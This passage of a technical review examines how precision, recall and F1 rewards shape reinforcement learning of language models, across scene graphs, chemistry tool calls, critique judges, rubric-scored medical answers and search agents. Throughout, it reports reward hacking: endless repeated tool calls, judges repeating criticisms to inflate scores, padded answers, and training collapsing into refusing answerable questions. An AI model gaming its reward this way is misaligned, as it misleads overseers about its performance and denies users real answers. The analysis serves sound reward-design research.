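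They chose thresholds to maximise F1 in three ways, and two of them gave very different predictions from the same model. Pooling the predictions for all labels produced no obvious irregularities. Macro-averaging, which computes a separate F1 for each label, led the system to assign several very rare terms to more than a third of the test articles. The table shows some of the terms it assigned most often.

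| Term | Articles tagged | Best F1 for the term | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2,346 | 0.916 | 0.458 |
| Male | 1,472 | 0.806 | 0.403 |
| Phosphinic Acids | 1,401 | 0.00015 | 0.000077 |
| Penicillanic Acid | 1,064 | 0.00085 | 0.00043 |
| Adult | 1,063 | 0.700 | 0.350 |
| Platypus | 980 | 0.00047 | 0.00023 |

Each threshold is half of the F1 beside it, as the theorem requires. The system tagged nearly as many articles with Platypus as with Adult. It still performed well overall because, under macro-averaging, false Platypus tags lower only the Platypus score, which would have been close to 0 anyway.

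Pooling has the opposite effect on a rare label that the model can't predict better than chance. False tags for that label lower the whole system's score, while the few missed cases barely affect it, so the score is highest when the model never uses the label. Choosing an averaging method can therefore mean choosing between two degenerate solutions for the same label.

Macro-averaging gives rare labels more influence in another way. Lipton and colleagues compare two labels, one that applies to half of the cases and one that applies to a tenth. Marking every case positive gives F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.18, for an average of 0.42. Perfect predictions on the common label would raise the average to 0.59, and on the rare label to 0.84.

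### When the list of correct items has gaps

Measuring recall exactly, unlike precision, requires a complete list of the correct items. In training, the scorer usually computes both measures by comparing the output with a reference list that people prepared in advance. Gaps in the list then affect precision too, because a correct item in the output counts as a false positive if the list omits it.

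*SGG-R³* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a severe case. It deals with scene graphs, which represent the objects in an image as nodes and the relations between them as labelled edges, such as "man wearing hat". Images in VG150, a widely used dataset, average about 11 labelled objects but only 4.8 labelled relations. Feng and colleagues conclude that most valid relations are not annotated. Even obvious ones, such as a building having a window, are often missing.

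Suppose an image has 17 valid relations and the reference list contains five of them. A model that returns all 17 has a measured recall of 1 but a measured precision of 5/17, or 0.29, so its F1 is 0.45. A model that returns only the five listed relations has an F1 of 1, although its true recall is 0.29. The reward is therefore higher for the less complete graph.

If annotators leave out relations at random, measured recall is still right on average, as it was with the randomly chosen songs in Cohen and colleagues' model. Measured precision is too low, but the model being scored can't raise its score by predicting which relations are missing.

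Gaps in the annotations do more harm when they follow a pattern, because a model can learn it. Suppose annotators list each of five striking relations 90 percent of the time and each of 12 obvious ones 10 percent of the time. The average list then has 5.7 relations. Returning only the five striking ones gives an F1 of about 0.84, so adding another relation raises F1 only if it has more than about a 0.42 chance of being counted as correct. Each obvious relation has a 0.1 chance, so leaving out all 12 gives a higher reward, even if the model is certain that every one is correct. Measured recall would be 0.79, compared with a true recall of 0.29.

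Measured recall can be too high in ordinary evaluations for a similar reason. If the reference list omits hard-to-find items that the system also missed, those misses don't lower the measured recall.

Feng and colleagues tried to fill the gaps before training. They had a larger model propose more relations for the labelled objects and kept those that closely resembled existing annotations. This increased the average from 4.8 to 17.4 relations per image. They used the longer lists for supervised training, where the model learns to imitate examples, but used the original lists for reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that the extra relations can contain errors.

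Dropping the precision term would remove the penalty for correct items that aren't listed, but also the penalty for false ones. Feng and colleagues accept part of this trade-off by evaluating object detection with recall instead of the usual precision-based measure, because they want the model to find plausible objects even if the annotators didn't label them.

### Two rewards for graphs from images

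CauSight, the system that learns causal graphs from images, uses a weighted sum. Its reward is:

λr × recall + λp × precision + λf × format

An edge counts as correct only if it points the right way and the model has located both objects closely enough. The format term checks that the output follows the required structure. The paper describes the precision term as a way to suppress false positives, but it gives no values for the three weights.

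Gaps are probably a smaller problem here than in VG150. The annotators considered every ordered pair of labelled objects in each image, and reviewers checked samples of their work. The graphs have 5.75 causal relations on average.

Reinforcement learning improved both measures considerably. The table shows averages over two test sets, in percent. The full system learns from worked examples of causal reasoning before reinforcement learning, and the third row shows results without that step.

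| Version | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.8 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| Worked examples only | 10.1 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 24.5 | 43.7 | 28.6 |
| Both | 31.2 | 45.5 | 34.4 |

These experiments remove whole stages of training, never the recall term alone, so they can't show how much of the improvement depends on it. If an empty graph had a precision of 1, the model's average graph at the start of reinforcement learning would have scored higher than an empty one only if recall had about nine times the weight of precision, since (1 − 0.066)/0.101 is about 9.2. Even after training, recall would need more than 1.7 times the weight of precision.

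*CauSight* doesn't specify how its scorer treats empty graphs. The model didn't learn to return them, perhaps because the scorer gave them a precision of 0, the format term excluded them, or the model never produced one during training. A modest recall term alone couldn't have made the model's average graph a better choice than an empty one.

Feng and colleagues use F1 instead, but only for the first of three steps. Their model lists the categories of object in the image, then locates each object, and finally lists the relations. The category reward is 2PR/(P + R), where P and R are the precision and recall of the category list. They say they chose F1 to reduce reward hacking, because it encourages complete lists and penalizes extra categories. An empty category list scores 0 if the scorer works from counts, but the published formula needs a convention for this case because precision is undefined.

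The rewards for the later steps lean towards recall. One gives each true object 1 point if the model gets both its category and its location right and half a point if it gets only one right, then averages over the true objects. For relations, one reward measures how closely the model's relations match the true ones, with up to three times as much weight on rare types. Another groups similar true relations into clusters and multiplies two numbers:

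- the share of clusters that the model's relations match
- the number of predicted relations in the matched clusters, divided by the number of true relations there

The second number has no upper limit in the published formula, so a model could keep raising it by adding relations similar to ones it had already found. The F1 term wouldn't penalize this, because it covers only the list of categories.

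Reinforcement learning raised the share of true relations found from 17.5 to 36.0 percent on VG150, and from 33.3 to 52.5 percent on a second dataset, PSG. It also increased the number of relations per image. Feng and colleagues give no weights for combining the rewards, and none of their experiments removes the F1 term. One experiment replaces the two relation rewards with ordinary relation recall, which lowers the shares to 34.6 and 50.4 percent. Both versions reward recall, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The main results measure only recall, so we can't tell from them how many of the additional relations were wrong.

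## What happens in training when recall outweighs precision?

If a reward measures only recall, it doesn't penalize extra output, so the best policy outputs everything it can. In practice, the output grows until it reaches an external limit, such as a cap on length or on the number of actions.

Several research groups have run into this failure while training language models. Most added a precision term, usually by switching to F1, and in one case the model later learned to exploit F1 as well.

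### Calling tools without stopping

The clearest experiment is in *One Policy Is Enough* (August 2026), which trains models to answer chemistry questions with software tools. One question asks for a compound's database identifier and then its molecular weight, which the model has to look up with that identifier. Each question needs two to six tool calls, and the average is 3.15.

The experiment trains Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct for 100 steps of GRPO. The recall reward is the share of the reference solution's tool calls that the model makes with the right arguments. The F1 reward also penalizes extra calls. Training skips the usual warm-up on worked examples, so nothing else keeps the model from exploiting a flaw in the reward. The table shows results on 200 test questions, where precision and recall count a call as correct if it uses the right tool.

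| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 | Calls per question | Repeated calls | Episodes without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 19.70 | 98.25 | 32.82 | 18.33 | 49.6% | 97.0% |
| F1 | 94.33 | 89.98 | 92.11 | 3.06 | 1.1% | 0.0% |

Before training, the model had a precision of 85.09 and a recall of 86.17. Training on recall raised recall by 12 points and lowered precision by 65. Almost half of the calls were to a tool the model had already used. Repeating an identical call can't raise recall, but the reward didn't penalize it.

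In 97 percent of episodes, the model used up its budget without writing an answer. A missing answer counts as wrong, so the model could have been correct in at most about 3 percent of episodes. The untrained model got 54 percent right, and the model trained on F1 got 60 percent right.

Neither reward depends on the final answer. The model trained on F1 probably learned to stop making calls and answer because further calls would lower its precision.

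Two other rewards with an F1 term worked about as well. One compares only tool names, and the other also gives credit for reporting the values the tools returned. Under both, the model made close to 3.15 calls per question and always answered.

The F1 reward didn't guarantee complete solutions, though. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, reached a precision of 93.10 but a recall of only 77.27. When it was first trained on worked examples and then given the same reinforcement learning, its recall was 95.07. The precision term removes the incentive to make useless calls, but a model may still need examples to learn which calls it is missing.

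### Repeating the same criticism

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains judge models to read two of other models' responses to the same prompt, write a critique and pick the better response. With only two options, a judge can easily make the right choice for bad reasons. For one existing 7-billion-parameter judge, 44 percent of the correct choices came with a flawed critique.

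Wang and colleagues therefore also rewarded critiques that made the same points as human-written critiques. Another language model listed the arguments in both critiques and counted the matches. The researchers treated the human critic's points as the correct items when measuring recall and precision.

Before training, they tested these measures on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand as correct or incorrect. With Gemini 2.5 Pro comparing all the arguments, recall was the most accurate measure in the test, matching 46 of the 49 labels, while F1 matched 42 and precision matched 39.

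It still failed as a reward because the judge learned to write far too many critical points, which raised its reward but made it worse on benchmarks. This problem couldn't have shown up in the 49 critiques because no model had written them to maximise recall.

Wang and colleagues used F1 instead. This worked at first, but late in a longer run the judge began to repeat identical criticisms. Its outputs became very long and its critique score rose, while its choices between responses got worse.

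Repetition can raise F1 if the scorer counts every copy of a correct point. Suppose a human critique makes two points, and the judge makes one of them plus one wrong point. If the judge then repeats its correct point three more times, its critique has four copies of that point and one wrong point. The score changes with how the scorer treats the copies, as the table shows.

| Critique and scoring rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
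|---|---|---|---|
| No repetition | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Repetition, every copy counts as correct | 4/5 | 1/2 | 0.62 |
| Repetition, only one copy counts as correct | 1/5 | 1/2 | 0.29 |
| Repetition, scorer merges the copies | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |

If the scorer counts every copy towards precision, the judge can raise its precision by repeating a correct point, without finding the human critic's other point. The published reward gives a correct choice a bonus if the critique's F1 is above 0.5, so in this example the judge would earn a bonus it wouldn't have earned without the copies. If the scorer also counted every copy towards recall, recall would be 4/2, and F1 could exceed 1.

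The fix was to instruct the scorer to check first whether the critique makes the same point several times and, if so, to set precision, recall and F1 to 0. The published instructions also include a rule to count only unique arguments, which should already keep copies from raising the score. Either that rule was added later, or GPT-5-mini, the scoring model, didn't always follow it.

Another possible cause is a second model that Wang and colleagues used in the run where the repetition appeared. This model predicted the critique score for training examples that had no human critique, and it may have given high scores to repetitive critiques.

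There is some indirect evidence that the repair worked. The main training run lasted 1,200 steps, and the resulting 7-billion-parameter judge used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques of a validation set. A judge trained only to make the right choice used 1,633. The benchmark results also improved. Over seven benchmarks, the judge's scores average 0.634, compared with 0.616 for a version trained without the critique reward. (The paper gives the first average as 0.648, which doesn't match the individual scores.)

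But Wang and colleagues don't report a run that differs only in the repetition check, and they don't say how often the judge repeated itself before or after they added the check. The check also depends on a language model recognising repetition, which is harder when the copies use different words.

### Long answers and checklists

Some rewards act like recall even though their designers don't call them that. *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions using a simulated search engine. Early experiments rewarded an exact match with the correct answer, and the models often wrote very long answers to increase the chance of including it.

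A strict exact match would give such an answer 0, so the reward probably accepted any answer that contained the correct one. Sun and colleagues replaced it with F1 over words, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers. If the correct answer is "Beijing", then "Beijing" scores 1 and "Beijing, Shanghai or Nanjing" scores 0.4. They made this change to stop the long answers but don't report how it affected length. Word overlap is a crude measure of correctness, since "not Beijing" would score 0.67.

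Checklists create a similar problem for open-ended questions, which have no single correct answer. In *rubric-based* training, each prompt comes with a list of criteria for a good response. A language model marks which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets. Most criteria require content to be present. In RubricHub, a widely used collection, only 8.6 percent require something to be absent. A response can therefore usually earn more reward by adding material, and it loses little for errors or padding.

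Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this harm in *Eat Your Precision* by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts from RubricHub. With the standard checklist reward, recall rose from 22.6 to 35.7 percent, but precision fell from 46.6 to 25.5 percent and responses became almost four times as long. The judge, GPT-5.4, preferred the trained model's response to the original model's only 3.1 percent of the time.

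In one response, the model answers a question about allergies and coughing, signs off with "Stay well! Qwen", and then starts answering again. It does this several times. In another, the model correctly calculates the work done by a force and then adds a verification step that contradicts the result.

### Defining precision for an essay

To add a precision term, Ryu and colleagues had to decide what counts as a correct item in free text. Their reward, called FORK, requires each sentence to be both necessary and factually correct:

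1. A language model splits the response into units of about one sentence and drops greetings, headings and transitions.
2. A grader, also a language model, links each checklist item to the sentences that help satisfy it. Each item has one credit to share equally among those sentences.
3. The grader sets a credit threshold for the response. A sentence is necessary if its total credit reaches the threshold.
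4. The grader separately checks each sentence for factual errors. A single false claim makes the whole sentence incorrect.
5. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct.

FORK then combines this precision with checklist recall in an F-beta score. Suppose a response has five sentences and the threshold is 0.5. One sentence satisfies two checklist items by itself and gets 2 credits, two sentences share an item and get 0.5 each, and the last two match nothing. The first three meet the threshold, so they count as necessary. If one of them contains an error, precision is 2/5.

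Sharing the credit discourages the kind of repetition that Wang and colleagues saw. If the response spread the shared item over four sentences instead of two, each would get 0.25 credits and none would count as necessary. However, the rule can also penalise a point that needs four sentences to explain. A lower threshold can allow for such points, but it also lets more repetition through.

Ryu and colleagues compared FORK with several other remedies on the medical test set. The table gives percentages except for length, which is probably in characters.

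| Reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to original model | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Standard checklist | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
| Checklist plus two general items | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 |
| Checklist with new items added during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 8,736 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

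The models could use at most 2,000 tokens (word fragments). At four or five characters per token, the average response under the standard checklist nearly reached that limit, so responses might have grown longer without it.

The two general checklist items require every part of the response to be necessary and every claim to be correct, but they barely helped. They probably carry too little weight in a long checklist, and because each covers the whole response, removing one bad sentence usually doesn't raise the reward. FORK raises the reward for each bad sentence the model leaves out.

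The paper's abstract highlights an increase from 10.6 to 68.0 percent in how often the judge preferred the trained model. The 10.6 percent comes from the best of the checklist rewards, a checklist that gains new items during training. With the standard checklist, the figure was 3.1 percent.

The overall preference reward, which has no explicit precision term, came close to FORK. With this reward, the grader judges whether the new response is better than the original model's, considering coverage, necessity and correctness. It scored 65.4 percent, though with lower recall than FORK. With a different prompt for the judge, it scored slightly higher than FORK on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, at 89.4 percent against 88.6. Its good result isn't surprising, because the reward is very similar to the final test, in which a judge also compares two responses.

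Ryu and colleagues also tested different ways to combine precision and recall. Replacing F1 with a simple average lowered recall from 32.5 to 26.2 percent and raised precision from 53.2 to 55.3 percent, because higher precision could make up for lower recall. Setting β to 1.25 gave 35.8 percent recall, about the same as the standard checklist, and 49.0 percent precision. Raising β to 2 lowered precision to 43.6 percent without improving recall.

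On science questions, FORK with β at 1.25 also beat the standard checklist. The judge preferred FORK's responses to the original model's 61.5 percent of the time, compared with 38.6 percent for the checklist. On ResearchQA, a separate set of research questions, those rates were 67.1 percent for FORK and 16.1 percent for the checklist, but FORK had lower recall, at 58.9 percent compared with 64.4 percent.

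Training with the standard checklist lowered the factual correctness of the medical responses from 4.90 to 3.77 on the judge's scale from 1 to 7, while training with FORK lowered it only to 4.81. The FORK model was also less concise than the original, but it scored higher on completeness and safety. The precision term prevented most of the damage from training on recall, and the gains in completeness made the responses better overall.

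Necessity is the least reliable part of the measure. When Ryu and colleagues asked their training grader directly which sentences were necessary, its judgments correlated at 0.53 with the majority view of three stronger models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness. This is why they developed the credit system. In a test on 40 responses, they removed sentences that the system had marked as unnecessary, and recall hardly fell until 40 percent of all sentences were gone. When they removed sentences that the grader had directly judged unnecessary, recall fell gradually from the start.

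### Relations that aren't in the image

Researchers who train models to produce scene graphs have reason to reward recall, because it is the field's standard measure. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Compile Scene Graphs with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced R1-SGG, which trains models for this task with GRPO. They tested three rewards, all based on recall. The main one is the share of true relations that the model finds, with the right labels and accurate enough locations for both objects, so extra relations don't lower it.

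On VG150, the recall of a model with 7 billion parameters rose from 9.62 percent after supervised training to 23.75 percent after reinforcement learning. On PSG, it rose from 24.73 to 43.48 percent. Some of the gain on VG150 came from better formatting, since 39.54 percent of the supervised model's outputs there were invalid. On PSG, fewer than 1 percent were invalid, so nearly all of the gain came from finding more relations.

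Chen and colleagues don't report precision for relations, so we can't tell from their results how many wrong ones the model added. In one example, a model trained without the supervised stage produces a graph in which a wheel is on a horse. They describe the full model's graph for the same image as richer in relations than the reference graph. The extra relations could be an improvement, because the annotations leave out many valid ones, but a recall reward would also allow the model to add false ones.

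Makarov, Gizetdinov and Yudin (2026), in *SceneGraphVLM*, argue that recall-based rewards lead to overfilled graphs with unsupported objects and relations. They keep R1-SGG's general approach but change the reward. For relations, leaving out the weights, it becomes:

recall + precision + F1 − (share of predicted relations that are wrong)^α

where α controls how steeply the penalty rises. A similar penalty applies to objects. The scorer matches each true relation with at most one predicted relation, so a copy of a correct relation counts as wrong. They report that the system does better on precision-oriented measures while keeping reasonable recall.

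Adding a penalty to the precision term brings back the risk of an empty output. If all the weights and α are 1, and a model's precision and recall both equal x, the relation reward is 3x − (1 − x), or 4x − 1. An empty list scores 0 under the published formula, which is higher than the score of any list with x below 0.25. A weak model could score higher by naming no relations. Makarov and colleagues start reinforcement learning from a model that has already had supervised training, which makes this less likely.

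To avoid encouraging the model to return empty lists, they removed training images with no annotated relations. Every relation the model names for such an image counts as wrong, so the reward favors an empty list, and the model could learn to return empty lists for other images too. This removed 1.9 percent of the training images in PSG and up to 17.8 percent in one selection of frames from PVSG, a video dataset. They also removed such images from the test sets, so the tests don't measure whether the model invents relations when there are none.

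### How far the precision terms were tested

The chemistry and checklist experiments are the best evidence that a precision term stops a model from flooding its output, because they compare rewards on the same model and measure both precision and recall. The evidence from scene graphs and *ZeroSearch* is weaker. Chen and colleagues didn't measure the problem that Makarov and colleagues set out to fix, and Sun and colleagues mention the long answers only as something they observed in early experiments.

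The experiments were also small. The chemistry comparison used one model, trained for 100 steps. Ryu and colleagues made three training passes over the medical prompts, or about 290 steps if each batch held 128 prompts. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest, one of Wang and colleagues' judges, had 32 billion.

Short runs may miss failures that take time to develop. Wang and colleagues' early experiments lasted 150 steps. After about 70 steps, judges trained with the F1 reward pulled ahead of those trained only to make the right choice, and they stayed ahead until the end. The repeated criticisms appeared only in longer runs. *One Policy Is Enough* concludes that a single precision term is sufficient, but its run was shorter than those early experiments.

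## Do minimum-output rules and penalties stop a model from not answering?

A recall term rewards a system for covering more of the correct items, but it requires a list of them. A designer can instead require a minimum amount of output or subtract points for a missing answer, and a program can check either rule without such a list. These rules often get a model to answer, but they don't make the extra output better. A penalty for wrong answers, however, can teach a model to stop answering.

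### Minimum and fixed sizes

If the designer of the six-candidate retrieval system requires at least three items but still rewards only precision, the system returns only the three safest candidates. The minimum then works much like fixing the size at three, and the designer again has to guess how many items to require.

A minimum set too high can also force errors. Suppose a query has one candidate with a probability of 0.95 and several with 0.1. If the minimum is three items, the system has to add two that are probably wrong, and expected precision falls from 0.95 to 0.383. If nothing is correct, as on the days without relevant tweets in the TREC campaigns, the only right answer is to return nothing, which the minimum rules out.

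A model can also meet a minimum-output rule by padding. If the scorer doesn't remove duplicates, the system can return its safest item three times and keep an expected precision of 0.95. A minimum number of words is even easier to meet, because a model can add sentences that make no checkable claim. Rewarding length has similar problems. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about charts, lists its length reward among the rewards that were prone to hacking. The remedy was to make the model lengthen its reasoning gradually, not from the start of training.

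### BLEU's brevity penalty

Machine translation has a softer version of the minimum-length rule. BLEU, a measure IBM researchers introduced in 2002, compares a translation with one or more human translations, called references. For each run length from one to four words, it computes a precision, the share of the output's runs that also occur in a reference. A run counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference that contains it most often, so repeating a correct word beyond that doesn't help.

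BLEU has no recall term, because references can word the same sentence differently and a good translation needn't contain all of their words. It uses a *brevity penalty* (BP) instead. If c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference:

- BP = 1 if c is at least r
- BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c is smaller than r
- BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4), where pₙ is the precision for runs of n words

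Suppose the reference has 20 words. The table compares three outputs, assuming that the unrelated words match nothing in the reference.

| Output | Length | Combined precision | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 words of the reference | 5 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Those 5 words and 15 unrelated ones | 20 | 0.179 | 1 | 0.179 |
| First 15 words of the reference | 15 | 1 | 0.717 | 0.717 |

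The penalty works well against very short outputs. It approaches 0 as the length does, so a nearly empty translation scores close to 0 even with perfect precision. But it also rewards padding. Adding 15 words of nonsense after the five correct words more than triples the score, because removing the penalty raises the score more than the loss of precision lowers it.

Standard BLEU adds up the lengths over a whole test set before applying its brevity penalty. This lets individual sentences vary in length, but it also lets long translations make up for missing ones. If a system's other translations are about 12 percent too long, it can leave out one sentence in ten without triggering the penalty.

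### A penalty for finding nothing

An F1 reward already gives a score of 0 to an empty output when there is something to find. Fakoor, Kainth and colleagues (2018) argue in *Direct Optimization of F-Measure for Retrieval-Based Personal Question Answering* that 0 isn't low enough. Their system stores notes that users dictate to a voice assistant, then picks out the ones that answer a later question, such as where a phone was left. In the training data, each question comes with about 21 notes, about 15 percent of which are relevant.

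The argument depends on how training uses the reward. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods, each update is the reward multiplied by the direction that would make the sampled output more likely. A reward of 0 therefore produces no update, and the system learns nothing from an output that was completely wrong. Fakoor and colleagues changed the reward as follows:

- If no note is relevant, returning nothing earns 1. Other outputs earn less, down to −0.1.
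- If relevant notes exist and the output has no true positives, the reward is −0.5.
- If F1 is no higher than 0.2, the reward is −0.01.
- Otherwise, the reward is F1.

The rule handles a justified silence well, but it scores an unjustified one the same as a wrong answer, so the model gains nothing by staying silent when there are relevant notes to return. The penalty also strengthens the incentive to return everything. Suppose 3 of 21 notes are relevant. Returning all 21 gives an F1 of 0.25. Returning one note gives 0.5 if it is relevant and −0.5 if it isn't, so the single note is the better choice only if its chance of being relevant is above 75 percent. With plain F1, the threshold would be 50 percent.

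Fakoor and colleagues report F1 scores 1.1 to 5.2 percent higher than with ordinary training across two models, two versions of the new training objective and three confidence thresholds.

### Search agents that stopped answering

In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a clear case of a model that learned not to answer under an F1 reward. They retrained Search-R1, a system in which a language model writes search queries, reads Wikipedia passages and then writes a short answer between two tags. They used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on seven question sets. They trained the models with PPO, which judges each output against a second network's prediction instead of a group average.

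One reward was exact match, which is 1 if the answer is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The other was F1 over words, which *ZeroSearch* used. Training on F1 was less stable and produced less accurate models, even when F1 was the measure, although F1 gives partial credit and so should have been easier to learn from.

To find out why, Xu and colleagues measured the answer rate separately from the accuracy of the answers. When the overall score dropped sharply, the model was answering fewer questions, but its accuracy on the ones it answered stayed about the same.

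They attribute this to the reward giving a missing answer and a wrong answer the same 0. Their modified reward, F1+, makes the missing answer worse:

R = F1 − α × [no search] − β × [no answer]

Each bracket is 1 if the model skipped that step and 0 if it didn't, and both α and β are 0.1. A model that searches and answers wrongly gets 0, one that searches and doesn't answer gets −0.1, and one that does neither gets −0.2. With these penalties, the model kept answering and training became stable. The table gives average scores over the seven test sets.

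| Model | Reward in training | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 |
| 7 billion parameters | Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 |
| 7 billion parameters | F1+ | 0.429 | 0.525 |
| 3 billion parameters | F1 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| 3 billion parameters | Exact match | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| 3 billion parameters | F1+ | 0.321 | 0.400 |

The fix is convincing, but the explanation is incomplete. Exact match also gives 0 to both wrong and missing answers, yet the models trained on it did better. Under either reward, an answer can't score below 0, so answering has a higher expected reward than not answering whenever there is any chance of being right. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model avoids the effort of complex reasoning, but the reward doesn't penalize effort.

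Another of their experiments also suggests that F1 isn't the only cause. When the prompt told the model to reason before every step, training on exact match sometimes collapsed too, and the model ended up refusing questions it could answer.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement over exact match comes from F1, because the comparison has no run that adds the same penalties to exact match. On the larger model, F1+ leads exact match by only 0.007 on the exact-match measure, and it is behind on two of the seven test sets. The gap nearly closed when Xu and colleagues trained with REINFORCE instead. Exact match then reached 0.437 on the larger model and F1+ reached 0.442, while on the smaller model the scores were 0.328 and 0.331. The penalties seem to matter most when training is otherwise prone to collapse.

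F1+ checks only that the model searched and answered, so one irrelevant query and one guess satisfy both conditions. It also scores a wild guess higher than an honest refusal, which is acceptable on a quiz but not in medicine.

### Two studies in which F1 did better

In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had already compared similar rewards and reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to search and answer, and measured how often its answer contained the correct one. Averaged over three test sets, the score was 60.6 percent after training on F1 and 39.7 percent after training on exact match. Most of the difference came from two of the sets; on the third, HotpotQA, the scores were 65.4 and 62.0 percent.

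However, their F1 reward also subtracted 2 whenever the output broke the required format, which included a final answer between tags. A missing answer therefore scored 2 points lower than a wrong one, 20 times the gap in F1+. Before training with this reward, the model went through a short stage that gave 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for correct formatting. When Song and colleagues skipped that stage with a Llama model, it never searched.

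The two rewards also had different scales. Exact match gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, while F1 ranged from 0 to 1, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit. A third reward gave 1 if the response contained the correct answer. It did almost as well as F1, at 59.5 percent, but often led to long answers padded with irrelevant information.

The formatting penalty could explain why R1-Searcher didn't stop answering. A more recent experiment makes that less certain. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a Qwen3.5 model with only 0.8 billion parameters, using GRPO and three rewards:

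- **Exact match** gave 0 to both wrong and missing answers.
- **Plain F1** did the same, without any formatting penalty.
- **F1 with a floor** gave 0.1 to an answer with no correct words if its format was valid, and 0 to a missing answer.

Each reward was run three times with different random seeds. After up to 180 training steps, the average exact-match score was 0.271 with the exact-match reward, 0.305 with plain F1 and 0.307 with F1 plus the floor. The exact-match reward came last in all three sets of runs. If the reward made no difference, the probability that a reward chosen in advance would come last all three times is 1/27, or about 4 percent, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

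Plain F1 had no protection against not answering here, and the model didn't collapse. Jayadas and colleagues conclude that neither model size nor a formatting term explains why the studies disagree, and that what triggers the collapse is still unknown. The training method doesn't easily explain the disagreement either, because GRPO worked for Jayadas and colleagues but was the least stable of the three methods Xu and colleagues tested.

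The small models sometimes failed to answer, mostly because they reached the output length limit. During training, missing answers coincided almost perfectly with outputs that reached this limit. On questions that take several searches, 22.8 percent of attempts ended without an answer after training on exact match, 12.7 percent after plain F1 and 5.0 percent after F1 with the floor. Among attempts that used two searches and finished, the model trained on exact match was the most accurate, at 38.6 percent, and the one trained with the floor was the least accurate, at 34.1 percent.

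The floor therefore got models to answer but did not make their answers much more accurate. With one seed, it raised the share of valid answers from 89.3 to 98.2 percent but exact matches by only 0.9 percentage points, and with another seed it lowered exact matches. It also made the training curve misleading. In one set of runs, the floor produced the highest reward of the three and the lowest rate of exact matches, because it rewarded wrong answers in the right format. Since the floor replaces F1 only when F1 is exactly 0, an answer with an F1 of 0.08 gets a lower reward than one with no correct words.

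### When should a model answer?

All of these rewards favour answering, however unsure the model is. The table shows why. It leaves out partial credit and assumes that the model has searched.

| Reward | Right | Wrong | No answer | Chance of being right needed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 or exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 | Anything above 0 |
| F1+ | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | None |
| R1-Searcher's F1 reward | 1 | 0 | −2 | None |
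| F1 with a floor | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | None |
| Error penalty of 3 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |

The last row belongs to a different family of rewards, which give 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Designers use them to discourage models from confidently stating falsehoods. If the model has probability p of being right, the average reward for answering is p − λ(1 − p), which is above 0 only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). This threshold, the same as for single items in retrieval, is 50 percent when λ is 1, 75 percent when λ is 3 and 90 percent when λ is 9.

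Suppose λ is 3 and a model faces two kinds of question in equal numbers. It has a 90 percent chance of being right on the easy ones and a 20 percent chance on the hard ones. Answering an easy question earns 0.6 on average, and answering a hard one loses 2.2. The three obvious policies have these average rewards:

- Answer everything: −0.8
- Answer nothing: 0
- Answer only the easy questions: 0.3

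Refusing every question is suboptimal, but it earns a much higher reward than answering every question, which is roughly what many models do when training starts. Training can therefore raise the reward a great deal by pushing the model toward refusing every question.

### How a model can learn to refuse everything

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training can get stuck at that bad solution. In their model, the policy computes a score for each question and turns it into a probability s of answering. A small change in the score changes s by s(1 − s) times as much. That factor is 0.25 when s is one half and shrinks towards 0 as s approaches 0 or 1.

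In the example, suppose the model starts by answering 88 percent of all questions. The collapse then goes through these steps:

1. The average reward for answering is −0.8, so training lowers the model's general willingness to answer. This lowers the scores of easy questions too, because the questions share parameters.
2. The easy questions pull the other way, since answering them earns 0.6. But the strength of that pull is proportional to s(1 − s).
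3. At the start, s(1 − s) is about 0.106. Once the model answers only one question in 10,000, it is about 0.0001. The signal that could teach the model to answer the easy questions is then roughly 1,000 times weaker.

The average reward rises throughout training, from about −0.7 towards 0, so the training curve looks like steady progress. In the theory, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time.

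Che and colleagues show that the KL penalty fails to prevent this for two reasons. First, its gradient with respect to the score is also multiplied by s(1 − s), so it weakens when it is most needed. Second, the total penalty for refusing everything is small, as it was for empty answers. With a starting model that refuses 12 percent of the time and a weight of 0.01, the penalty is 0.021, while the reward improves by 0.7.

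A KL penalty computed in the opposite direction from the one standard training uses would work better. It measures how badly the new policy covers the starting model's behavior, so it grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches 0.

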